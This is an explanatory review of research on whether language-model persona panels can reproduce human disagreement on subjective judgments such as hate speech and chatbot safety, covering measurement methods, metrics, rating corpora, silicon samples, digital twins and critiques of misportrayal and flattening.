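# Whether simulated personas reproduce human disagreement well enough to guide human review of AI

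## What personas are asked to reproduce, and how a match is measured

In work on language models, a persona is a described person or viewpoint that a developer tells a model to answer as. A demographic persona has traits such as age, race or education; other personas have a stance, such as "protect free expression". Developers put the same item to a set of personas, called a panel, and treat the differences between the answers as an estimate of how real people would disagree. Most of this work concerns judgments with no agreed right answer, such as whether a comment is hateful or a chatbot's reply is safe. According to *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024), some researchers hold that models have read enough human writing to simulate groups faithfully, while others find the simulations inaccurate and stereotyped.

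Here is a comment that people did dispute: "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built." Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, took it from a public corpus in which several people had rated each comment for hate speech. On a scale from 0 (identical ratings) to 1, built from the standard deviation of the ratings, human disagreement on this comment came to 0.82. The average over the thousand comments in their test works out at about 0.66. They also gave the comment to five personas. The two with instructions to weigh harm and community norms returned "remove", and the two with instructions to weigh free expression and the law returned "keep". (Wawer and Chudziak don't give the verdict of the fifth, whose instruction was to weigh context.)

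A developer could use that split in two ways. The first, which Wawer and Chudziak have in mind, is to send a comment to a human reviewer when the panel disagrees and let software decide when it doesn't. The second is to record the panel's verdicts instead of asking people, when the developer wants a varied public's feedback on which comments to allow or which chatbot replies to train towards.

For escalation, the panel only has to diverge more on the comments that people dispute than on the rest, and it doesn't much matter whether the free-expression persona resembles a real person. Replacement is far more demanding because no human sees the comment afterwards, so the panel has to produce the right proportions of "keep" and "remove" and attribute them to the right groups.

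### From a prompt to a distribution

In persona prompting, the developer puts a description of a person or group before the question, and the model produces an answer to fit it. Meister and colleagues used requests as short as "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats." In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) built profiles from one or two of four traits (gender, age, race and education), then added the question, the text to judge and five lettered options from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". A single model usually produces every answer in such a panel, so the personas share its blind spots.

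A single reply from one persona can't show how answers are distributed across a group of people, so researchers have three main ways of producing a distribution.

The method that takes the least computation is to read the model's token probabilities. Before outputting each token (a word or piece of a word), a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the options are A to E, the researcher takes the probabilities of those five letters, rescales them to sum to one, and reads 0.46 on B as 46% of the group choosing B. But these probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options, especially in instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. Occhipinti and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means it is spread evenly. Base models, which are trained only to continue text,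 averaged 0.92, while instruction-tuned models averaged 0.27.

The researcher can also ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness switched on, and count the answers. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, drew ten answers per item. Meister and colleagues instead had the model write thirty answers in one string.

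The researcher can also ask the model directly what percentage of a group would give each answer. This is perspective-taking, because the model estimates how the group would judge the item instead of answering as a particular person.

The method used to read a model's answers can greatly change how well they appear to match. Meister and colleagues told a model the bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the bias stated in the prompt, while thirty-flip strings and stated percentages came much closer. On survey and book-preference questions, they measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to another option to match the real group. GPT-4's error was 0.55 by token probabilities, 0.28 by thirty-answer strings and 0.23 by stated percentages. Spreading the probability evenly over the options gives 0.36, so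 GPT-4 did worse than this baseline by the first method and better by the other two. Flattening its token probabilities reduced the error to 0.27, which suggests that most of the problem was too much probability on too few options. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) is one of the later papers that rely on stated percentages for this reason.

Ni and colleagues found something similar for labelling tasks. Stated percentages tracked human disagreement better than repeated sampling in 95% of 120 matched comparisons, but they predicted the majority's verdict better in only 28%.

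### Four different targets

"The personas match the public" can mean any of four things, which are often confused. The personas may reproduce a group's average rating, the within-group spread (how much members of one group differ from each other), or the between-group difference (how far apart two groups' averages are). Or the panel may identify the items people dispute, regardless of who is on which side. Success at any one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

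Occhipinti and colleagues give the real example of a profane Reddit comment about men who legislate on women's bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was. With the options numbered 1 to 5, the men gave 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. A model that returned 2.5 for each group would match both averages and the zero difference between them, but it would not show that the men barely differed from one another while the women's ratings spanned the whole scale.

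The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.25 for the men, 2.75 for the women and 1.5 for all eight together. None of that 1.5 comes from a difference between the men's average and the women's. So a panel of one male and one female persona, each returning its group's exact average, would show no disagreement on a comment that people dispute.

Personas can also reproduce the disagreement between groups but get each group's views wrong. If two groups average 2.0 and 2.5 and their personas return 3.5 and 4.0, the gap is exact but both averages are 1.5 points too high. Or a panel might split on exactly the right comments but with the sides swapped, so that the personas for the stricter group vote "keep" and those for the more lenient group vote "remove". That panel would be perfect for deciding which comments to escalate, but its votes would mislead anyone who used them in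 place of the public's.

### Scoring the match

Earth mover's distance compares two whole distributions on an ordered scale. It treats each distribution as heaps of earth along the scale, and multiplies the amount of earth that has to move by the number of steps it moves. Turning the women's ratings above into the men's means moving half of them from 1 to 2 (0.5 × 1 step) and a quarter of them from 5 to 3 (0.25 × 2 steps), for a total of 1.0. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so Occhipinti and colleagues divide by 4 and subtract the result from 1. This gives the two groups a similarity of 0.75, although their averages are identical. On the same comment, the open-weight model Llama 70B scored 0.91 against the men when it answered as a man. When it answered as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and scored only 0.67 against the women.

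The correlation between predicted and human variance measures whether a model predicts more disagreement on the items people dispute more. If a share *p* of people call a comment toxic, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 for an even split and falls to zero when everyone agrees. The researcher computes the human and model variances for every comment, then correlates them; 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Say 50%, 20% and 0% of people call three comments toxic, and a model predicts 20%, 10% and 0%. The human variances are 0.25, 0.16 and 0, and the model's are 0.16, 0.09 and 0. The correlation is 0.996, which is nearly perfect, even though the model predicted a lopsided split on the comment that divided people evenly. Ni and colleagues also point out that 20% and 80% have the same variance, so a model can get the majority verdict backwards without lowering the correlation.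 They therefore compare the percentages directly as well.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. Suppose two people label 100 comments, each calls 30 of them toxic, and they agree on 80. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would agree on 58 on average (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58). Their agreement is 22 points above chance out of a possible 42, so kappa is 0.52. Values on subjective tasks can be lower. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites 0.27 for a corpus of emotion labels and 0.46 for one of hate speech, which are conventionally considered low and moderate. A persona whose kappa with a person is 0.4 may match that person about as well as a second person would.

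Escalation is a sorting problem, and AUROC and F1 are standard scores for sorting. Wawer and Chudziak, for instance, counted the most disputed quarter of comments as the ones to find. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines AUROC as the probability that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose persona divergence is 0.9 and 0.4 on two disputed comments, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on three undisputed ones. The disputed comment has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

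F1 also needs a cut-off. If the developer escalates everything above 0.5, the reviewer receives two comments, one of which is disputed. Precision (the share of escalated comments that are disputed) and recall (the share of disputed comments that reach the reviewer) are both one half, so F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises F1 to 0.8, although the panel hasn't changed. The F1 from escalating every comment also depends on how many are disputed. Where a quarter are, it is 0.40, so an F1 of 0.5 on such a task is only 0.10 higher than escalating everything would score.

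### Where the human ratings come from

All of this requires corpora that keep each person's rating instead of one final label. Measuring Hate Speech, the source of the comment about "these people", has 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, rated by 11,143 people (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*). Most of the comments have fewer than four raters. After Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) removed those in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, 5,990 comments remained, with about 11 raters each.

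DICES-350 contains 350 chatbot conversations in which users tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe replies (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). 123 people in the United States, recruited to balance age and racial groups, judged the safety of every conversation. After quality checks, 104 raters remained for each conversation, compared with the more usual three to five.

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduces POPQUORN, a dataset rated by samples of people recruited to mirror the US population by sex, age and race. In one part, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness, with an average of 8.7 ratings per comment. Agreement was low (0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for many raters). With the comment and other traits held constant, Black raters gave scores roughly 0.3 points higher than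 White raters did on the five-point scale, and men's and women's scores did not detectably differ.

Civil Comments is the largest dataset here, with 1.8 million comments from online news sites. Its publisher, Google's sister company Jigsaw, later released the individual judgments of almost 9,000 raters, usually three to ten per comment, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Researchers can still discard the disagreement in such data. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) converts the proportion of raters who call a comment toxic into a majority verdict, so a comment that six in ten call toxic gets the same label as one that all ten do.

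The number of raters matters because a handful of people represents their group only roughly. Meister and colleagues calculate that even thirty draws from a group's true distribution differ from it by 0.115 on average, which is half of GPT-4's lowest error. With four men and four women, much of any gap between a persona and its group could be due to chance in who took part.

### Why people disagree

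Even reliable figures on human disagreement don't show what people disagreed about. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) traces problems with labels to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility (the item lacks the information needed to judge it), subjectivity and the rater's identity. The paper draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten members of annotation teams.

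Raters may have disagreed about the comment on "these people" for several reasons. If one rater pictured immigrants and another pictured the government, they were answering different questions. Wawer and Chudziak accept that the missing referent may explain the split as well as any conflict between preventing harm and protecting speech. Reclaimed slurs raise the same difficulty, because whether one is hate speech depends on who wrote it (*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, 2026). Even when raters saw each Reddit comment in the context of its thread, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) found in *ToxiREX* that apparent disagreements often came from different but defensible readings.

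Some splits do seem to reflect differences in values. Zhang and Çöltekin cite a tweet joking that Donald Trump must love April Fools' Day, because fake news is acceptable for once. On a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 2 (offensive), six raters gave it 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2. Some apparently saw contempt and others ordinary political humour. Zhang and Çöltekin propose an index to distinguish opposing camps like these from scattered ratings. It multiplies twice the smaller camp's share of all raters by the share who did not choose the middle rating. The tweet scores the maximum of 1, whereas ratings of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 would score 0.44.

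Some human disagreement comes from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters, including some who had rushed and some who had given every conversation the same label. Conscientious raters also change their answers. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four labelling tasks. Personas shouldn't reproduce this carelessness and inconsistency, which limit how strongly any measure can correlate with human variance. Agreement doesn't prove quality either. Harvey and colleagues warn that raters may agree because they misread an unclear instruction in the same way.

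## The case that models can estimate what groups think

The best argument for using a language model is that its estimate could be closer to a group's average than the average of a small sample would be. Four or five raters can easily misrepresent their group, because so much depends on who happened to take part. A model's training text covers far more people than any rater will ever meet, and the model gives almost the same estimate each time.

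### Silicon samples

The idea of using a model as a stand-in for a population took hold in political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned each real survey respondent's traits into a first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white") and had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, continue the text. They called the resulting answers a silicon sample.

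Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 has many biases, rather than the single one people usually talk about, and that the right backstory selects the bias of a particular kind of person. They used the term algorithmic fidelity for how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those in human subgroups. They proposed four criteria for it, none with a numerical threshold. The output should pass for human writing, readers should be able to infer the backstory from the output, the output should follow naturally from the backstory, and the relationships between traits, attitudes and behaviour should match those in human data.

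Backstories also deal with the objection that people who write online aren't a cross-section of the public. Let *B* be a backstory and *V* a vote. The share of the population voting a certain way is the sum, over all backstories, of P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*). Researchers can take P(*B*), the share of people with each backstory, from a representative survey, so the model only has to supply P(*V* | *B*), the share of people with a given backstory who vote that way.

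The first of three tests used four-word lists describing Democrats or Republicans, some written by people and others by GPT-3. Argyle and colleagues showed 7,675 lists to 2,873 people, who judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by a human. These readers also guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

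The second test used votes in three presidential elections, as recorded by the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. GPT-3 estimated the Republican share at 39.1% in 2012, 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2% in the survey. Its predictions matched individual respondents' votes 85% to 89% of the time. But the backstories included party and ideology, which strongly predict how Americans vote. In 2020, agreement was close to chance for pure independents, at 53%, compared with 97% for strong partisans.

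In the third test, GPT-3 received a respondent's real answers to eleven questions and predicted the twelfth. The associations between answers were about as strong in its output as in the survey.

Later work suggests that the real answers in the prompt mattered a lot, and that filling a gap in a real person's answers is much easier than inventing a whole person. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) had models fill in the same 2016 questionnaire from blank. A classifier could tell the generated respondents from the real ones with over 99% accuracy.

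Other follow-ups were more favourable. Kozlowski and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 whose training text ended in October 2019, so it contained nothing about COVID-19. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), the model still reproduced the partisan differences over COVID-19 policy in 84% of cases. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) summarises a review of 285 comparisons between simulated and human samples, which concluded that models reproduce surface patterns but miss many deeper ones, and are most credible for the early stages of designing a study. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found wide variation between models, weak estimates for subgroups and severe sensitivity to prompt wording.

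### People and models as estimators

The most developed version of the favourable case treats models as estimators of group opinion rather than as simulated people. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare perspective-taking by people and by models. They ask which comes closer to the same unknown number, such as the share of women who would find a given comment toxic. Nobody has asked all women, so a person has to extrapolate from acquaintances and experience, and a model from text.

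They distinguish between systematic error from having the wrong people in mind and systematic error from misjudging how those people would react. Their example is an older rater estimating how Gen Z would judge the slang word "slay". The rater may know few young people, and may also think the word is violent when young people use it as praise. When both mistakes shift the estimate in the same direction, the combined squared error is larger than the sum of the separate squared errors. If each lowers the estimate by 10 points, the combined squared error is 20² = 400, while the separate squared errors add up to 200.

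Amin and colleagues expect this compounding to be common in people, because a person's social circle shapes both whom they know and how they judge. In a model, the first error comes mainly from gaps in the training text and the second from later training and prompting, so the two are less likely to compound. This hypothesis is plausible, but the experiments don't measure the two errors separately.

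The total error is easier to pin down. Write each estimate as the true share, plus a bias μ common to all estimates of that kind, plus a leftover *r* that averages zero. Let *V* be the variance of *r*, and let γ be the correlation between the leftovers of any two estimates. Now average *k* estimates:

- The bias is the same in every estimate, so the average still has bias μ.
- The variance of the average is 1/*k*² times the sum of *k* variances, each equal to *V*, and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, each equal to γ*V*. This simplifies to γ*V* + (1 − γ)*V*/*k*.
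- Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, which gives:

mean squared error = μ² + γ*V* + (1 − γ)*V*/*k*

Adding estimates shrinks only the last term. The middle term is a floor set by mistakes that the estimators share, such as those of raters who have all absorbed the same media, so adding more raters of the same kind won't lower it.

For direct labels, where randomly chosen members of the group give their own opinions, μ and γ are zero. If a share *p* of the group finds the comment toxic, the error of *k* labels is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. This is large when *k* is 1, because a single yes or no gives an estimate of either 100% or 0%. A model's answers barely vary, so its error stays close to μ² however many times someone asks. A single model estimate is therefore more accurate than a single group member's label whenever μ² plus the model's small variance is less than *p*(1 − *p*).

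### What an estimate is worth in labels

Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments. An earlier study had collected direct ratings from about 55 women and 54 men per comment, and Amin and colleagues added about 15 non-binary raters per comment. They treated the share of each group that called a comment toxic as the true value. Separate participants and the models estimated that share without seeing any ratings. The researchers then drew one to ten labels or estimates at random, repeated this 1,000 times, and measured the error.

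A single estimate from a GPT model was closer to the truth than a single person's estimate for all three groups. People tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic. Averaging several people's estimates improved accuracy at first, but the improvement then levelled off, as the formula predicts when raters share mistakes. People were less accurate when estimating for another gender, especially women estimating men's judgments. For the female group, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct labels from women.

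Suppose 60% of a group finds a comment toxic. An estimate of that share from four labels is typically off by √(0.6 × 0.4 / 4) ≈ 0.245, or about 25 percentage points. A model that is worth four labels on this comment is typically off by the same amount, so it might put the share at 35% or 85%. With fifty labels, the typical error is 7 points. A model must be more accurate to be worth four labels on a lopsided comment. If 90% of the group finds a comment toxic, four labels are typically off by 15 points.

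So the result reflects how little a few labels reveal as well as how much models know. On a disputed comment, an estimate can beat one label without any knowledge of the group. Always answering "50%" gives a smaller expected squared error than a single label when the true share is between about 15% and 85%, and a smaller one than four labels when it is between about 28% and 72%. The 120 comments covered a range of toxicity, and always answering "50%" would do badly on those that nearly everyone or nearly no one finds toxic. A model's three-to-five-label average could still depend heavily on such comments, which are the ones a developer least needs help with.

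Many datasets nonetheless have about three to five labels per comment, from all groups combined. A developer with one or two labels from women per comment could reasonably prefer a model's estimate of what women think. This saves little money per comment. Amin and colleagues paid non-binary raters $1.40 to label 24 comments, or about 6 cents a label, so four labels cost about 23 cents before fees. But the savings add up over a million comments, and finding enough members of a small group can be harder than paying them.

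The pollster G. Elliott Morris and the survey company Verasight found that simulated polls missed real figures on Donald Trump's approval and voting for Congress by 4 to 23 points, according to FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). Verasight has a commercial interest in human respondents. By the same conversion, an error of 4 points is typical of a random sample of about 150 people on an evenly split question, and an error of 23 points is typical of a sample of about 5.

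*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support for the argument. In the study, 555 Americans rated how appropriate various behaviours are in various places, such as laughing at a job interview, with about 40 ratings for each of 555 combinations. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer than any participant's own ratings. Three later models were closer than 96% to 99% of participants. The comparison was uneven, though, because only the models were trying to predict the average. A participant who sincerely disagreed with the majority counted as inaccurate.

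### Stable and wrong

Low variance makes a single estimate useful, but it also makes a biased model look trustworthy. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while people rated it at 7.7. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal a mistake like this. Asking a different model might not help either, because Strimling and colleagues found that the models' errors were correlated. Amin and colleagues got modest improvements by mixing models from different families, but the mixtures were often still worse than the best single model.

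*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) gives an example of this false confidence. It used GPT-3.5 to simulate ANES respondents rating social and political groups from 0 to 100, then calculated margins of error as if the answers came from people. The resulting ranges contained the true average in only 3% of cases. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but with any biased model, more simulated answers narrow the range without moving its centre closer to the true average.

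Amin and colleagues also used the 104 raters of DICES-350 to look for groups on which models do worse. Error rose in all 16 models they tested as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. It was also generally higher for less common groups, such as Black raters compared with White raters. Some of this would happen however good the model was, because the estimates are compared with averages from small subsets of 104 people, which are noisy. But noise can't explain everything, because several models improved when the target narrowed from Gen Z to Gen Z men and then to Gen Z men with no education beyond high school. Amin and colleagues suggest that the training text may represent this last group well.

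Switching on a model's built-in reasoning often made its estimates worse. In the reasoning traces, Amin and colleagues saw models stop estimating what people would say and start applying a definition of toxicity. For a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH", one Qwen model reasoned that non-binary people weren't the target and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, when 89% actually did. Reasoning tended to lower the estimates, so it made models more accurate if they had been guessing too high and less accurate if they had been guessing too low.

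An estimator can also get each group's average roughly right by knowing how toxic people in general find a comment, without knowing how the groups differ. Amin and colleagues checked for this by correlating the estimated gap between two groups on each comment with the real gap. For women and men, the best model reached 0.34, compared with 0.27 for people estimating for their own gender and 0.35 for people estimating for another. For men and non-binary people, human estimators reached 0.31, while several large models scored between 0.05 and 0.08. All of these correlations are weak, so much of the models' accuracy on averages seems to come from general knowledge of what offends people.

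In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) devised a check that needs no human data. They had nine models rate the potential harm of disputed claims, answering as men, as women and as the average person. If the answers describe one population, the average person's rating should fall between the other two. Only 12 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met this condition for at least 80% of claims. The test is hard to pass when a model gives men and women nearly identical ratings, because that leaves almost no room between them. Developers who plan to rely on simulated group averages can still run it in an afternoon.

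### Interviews and digital twins

Models can simulate people more accurately when researchers give them more than demographic traits. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and also surveyed them. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each participant. Given only demographic traits, the model matched 60.4% of a person's answers on the General Social Survey, barely more than the 59.3% from always picking the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey responses, excluding the questions being tested, raised this to 72.8%. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time.

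Simulated averages also improved. The average for a question was off by 0.31 standard deviations with demographics alone and by 0.16 with interviews and surveys. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of 1/√*n* standard deviations, so these errors match those of samples of at most about 10 and 39 people. This is real progress, but it took two-hour interviews with over a thousand people. Asking those people a new question directly would give a far better average, so the method makes sense only when researchers reuse the agents for many questions, as Park and colleagues recommend.

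Participants and agents also took part in five experiments. The simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the real ones, although five is a small number of experiments. The simulated effects were also typically 4.9 times too large. A developer could tolerate errors of that kind if they only wanted to rank comments, but not if they needed the actual percentages.

Digital twins are models of specific people, built from their earlier answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from more than 500 answers per person and compared them with the real people on 164 new outcomes. The twins' averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error of a sample of about ten people. The twins were about as accurate about individuals as personas with only demographic traits (0.748 and 0.746, on a scale where random answers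 score 0.629). They were somewhat better than those personas at ranking people, but the correlation was only 0.20.

Weak individual predictions matter even to someone who only wants an average. A researcher can ask a small number of real people, measure how far off their digital twins are on average, and subtract that bias from the average of all the twins. But the twins reduce the number of people needed only if they predict who will be above and below the average. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins could reproduce average effects while predicting little about how individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer profiles didn't reliably reduce the number of people needed.

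The most encouraging recent figures come from *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), which tested a model designed for group estimates and small enough to run on a laptop. The model got the direction of differences between groups right in 84.3% of cases. On new questions from survey families it had already seen, about 4.5% of the answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% if the national figure were used for every group. The model's estimates therefore contain some information about the groups, but the national result alone would provide most of their accuracy.

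### From an average to a disagreement

All of this concerns averages, and Amin and colleagues say that their framework leaves out disagreement within a group. They think this partly explains why they got better results than many persona studies, since an average is easier to estimate than the full range of individual opinions. Their evidence supports asking a model for a percentage, but it doesn't show that a panel of personas would split in the same proportions or that simulated groups would be as varied as real ones.

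For a yes-or-no judgment, however, the average does determine the disagreement, because the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes. An accurate percentage would be enough to find the comments that divide a group. But the effect of a 25-point error can depend on its direction. If the true share is 60%, the variance is 0.24. An estimate of 35% gives 0.23 and correctly marks the comment as disputed, while an estimate of 85% gives 0.13 and makes it look nearly settled. With graded ratings, even a perfect average doesn't determine how much people disagree, as the Reddit comment about legislators showed.

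Amin and colleagues also accept that when the stakes are high, direct judgment by the people affected may matter more than a statistically better estimate of what those people think.

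## The case that personas misrepresent the people they name

Critics of persona prompting object that an estimate can be close to a group's average and still be a poor substitute for hearing from its members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) make this case most fully in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*. If a developer asks a model to speak as a blind person and uses the answer in place of a blind person's, they expect the answer to resemble an outsider's idea of blind people (misportrayal) and repeated answers to vary too little (flattening). They also object that the prompt treats identity as an essence that fixes what someone thinks. They softened the title from that of an earlier workshop version, *Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Participants* (2024).

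### Where the faults are supposed to come from

Personas can misportray a group partly because of who wrote the text that names it. A model learns to predict the next word in text that people have written, and most writers don't mention their race or gender. If a Black woman doesn't mention hers in a restaurant review, nothing connects the review to the words "Black woman". When those words appear, the writer may well be someone else describing Black women, so a prompt containing the phrase draws on text about the group as well as text by its members.

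Suppose outsiders write 70% of the text that mentions a group. If 80% of members find a comment toxic, but outsiders think only 50% of them do, a model that reproduces the mixture will estimate 59% (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50). Wang and colleagues expect this error to be worst for groups that other people discuss more than members do. Examples include White people, who seldom remark on being White, and non-binary people and people with impaired vision, whom others often debate.

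Wang and colleagues attribute flattening, the loss of differences within a group such as those between Black women and White women, to the penalty used in training. This penalty, called cross-entropy, is larger when the model gave less probability to the word that actually came next. They argue that it rewards the likeliest answer and discourages a wide range of acceptable ones.

The objection that personas reduce people to essences concerns the prompt more than the training. A developer who adds "a woman" and "a man" to a panel to get varied answers has already assumed that gender makes answers vary. GPT-4 used openings such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey" when it answered as a Black woman, and "Hey buddy" when it answered as a White man.

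### The study of 3,200 people

Wang and colleagues recruited 100 members of each of 16 groups in the United States, and another 100 people outside each group to answer on its behalf. The groups were defined by race, gender, combinations of the two, age or disability. Participants wrote free-text answers about what life is like for a member of the group and about political issues on which the groups tend to differ. Those in the race and gender groups also did a more constrained task, either judging whether messages were toxic or rewording complaints positively.

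Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) each gave 100 answers per persona. To compare these with the human answers, Wang and colleagues converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured how far each model answer was from the nearest answer by a group member and the nearest by an outsider. Five other measures used average distances, shared words or ratings on a five-point scale. Applying all six measures to the four models gave 24 tests per question.

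When asked about life as a member of the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of group members in 23 of 24 tests for White personas, 18 for personas with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary personas. On the two political questions, this happened in 32 of 48 tests for non-binary personas, 27 for both Gen Z personas and those with impaired vision, 26 for women and 15 for White personas. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

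There was no such effect on the toxicity and rewording tasks, where neither the human groups nor the personas differed much. The toxicity result matters here because judging toxicity is much more like reviewing AI outputs than describing one's life is.

The counts are also weaker evidence than they appear. They show how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, and the six measures are based on the same answers. In many cases, members and outsiders did not differ significantly from each other, so a model being closer to one group than the other means little.

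Some participants also seem to have taken their answers from a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight of the 32 sets of answers to check for this. Eight of the 100 outsiders answering for women seemed to have done so, compared with none of the women. For non-binary people, six outsiders and two members seemed to have done so. Wang and colleagues left these answers in, which would make the models look more like outsiders. The nearest-answer measures are especially vulnerable, since one chatbot-written answer could be the closest match for many of the model's answers. The eight sets did not include those for White people or people with impaired vision.

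The evidence of flattening is more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure, and across 100 answers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. Non-binary personas often described how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored. Real non-binary participants gave more varied accounts, and one of them uses both "he" and "they".

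### Likely faults or unavoidable ones

Wang and colleagues predict that newer models will have the same faults as long as developers train them on ordinary online text with the same kind of penalty. This prediction is too strong for flattening, because the average penalty is lowest when a model matches the real split of opinion and rises when it exaggerates the majority. Suppose 60% of writers would keep a comment and 40% would remove it. A model that gives "keep" a probability of *q* has an average penalty of −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*), which is 0.67 when *q* is 0.6 and 0.98 when *q* is 0.9.

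Later training is a more likely cause. Occhipinti and colleagues found that base models spread their probability far more evenly than instruction-tuned ones. Wang and colleagues tested no base models. Even Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, which they included because its training data left out moralising answers, had been further trained on conversations. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) lists mode collapse, in which a model favours the most common patterns in its training data too heavily, as one main cause of uniform output, along with biases in the data and in sampling.

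Misportrayal is harder to dismiss, because even a model that matched its training text perfectly would reproduce what outsiders wrote about a group. But the mix of insiders' and outsiders' words depends on the prompt. "As a blind person, I" is more likely than "blind people" to precede a blind person's words, and a model can learn the difference. Wang and colleagues also make no claim about models whose initial training uses human feedback, or whose training text identifies who wrote it. The mechanism therefore makes misportrayal likely, but not unavoidable, where outsiders wrote most of the relevant text.

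Using names instead of racial labels is one way to change the mixture, since people's writing appears with their name more often than with a label for their race. Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. On the questions about life and politics, this often brought the answers for Black personas closer to those of real Black men and women, though differences remained. The improvement was smaller for White personas.

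Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested nine types of prompt on five open-weight models and 15 combinations of race and gender. They counted the words that each group's personas used unusually often to describe themselves, compared with White or male personas. The count was lower when prompts used surnames instead of explicit labels. It was also lower in an interview format, in which the persona states its race and gender in answer to a question and the model continues from there. With explicit labels, some models also answered English prompts in other languages when the persona was Hispanic, but using surnames almost eliminated this problem.

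Less stereotyped wording didn't necessarily mean more accurate opinions. On survey questions, the best model's average distance from the real answers was 0.14 with a direct label such as "You are a Hispanic woman", compared with 0.25 for random answers. The interview format reduced the distance to 0.12 with a label, but using surnames left it at 0.14. Names also bring their own associations. Lutz and colleagues found that a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", meant to suggest a Black American, became a history enthusiast from Paris. In stories that *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2025) collected from Claude, "Juan" was a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once.

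Wang and colleagues tried to reduce flattening by raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random but doesn't add points of view. GPT-4 matched people on the variety of words only at a temperature of 1.4 (the default is 1), where it produced nonsense. Even then, it fell short on the three other measures.

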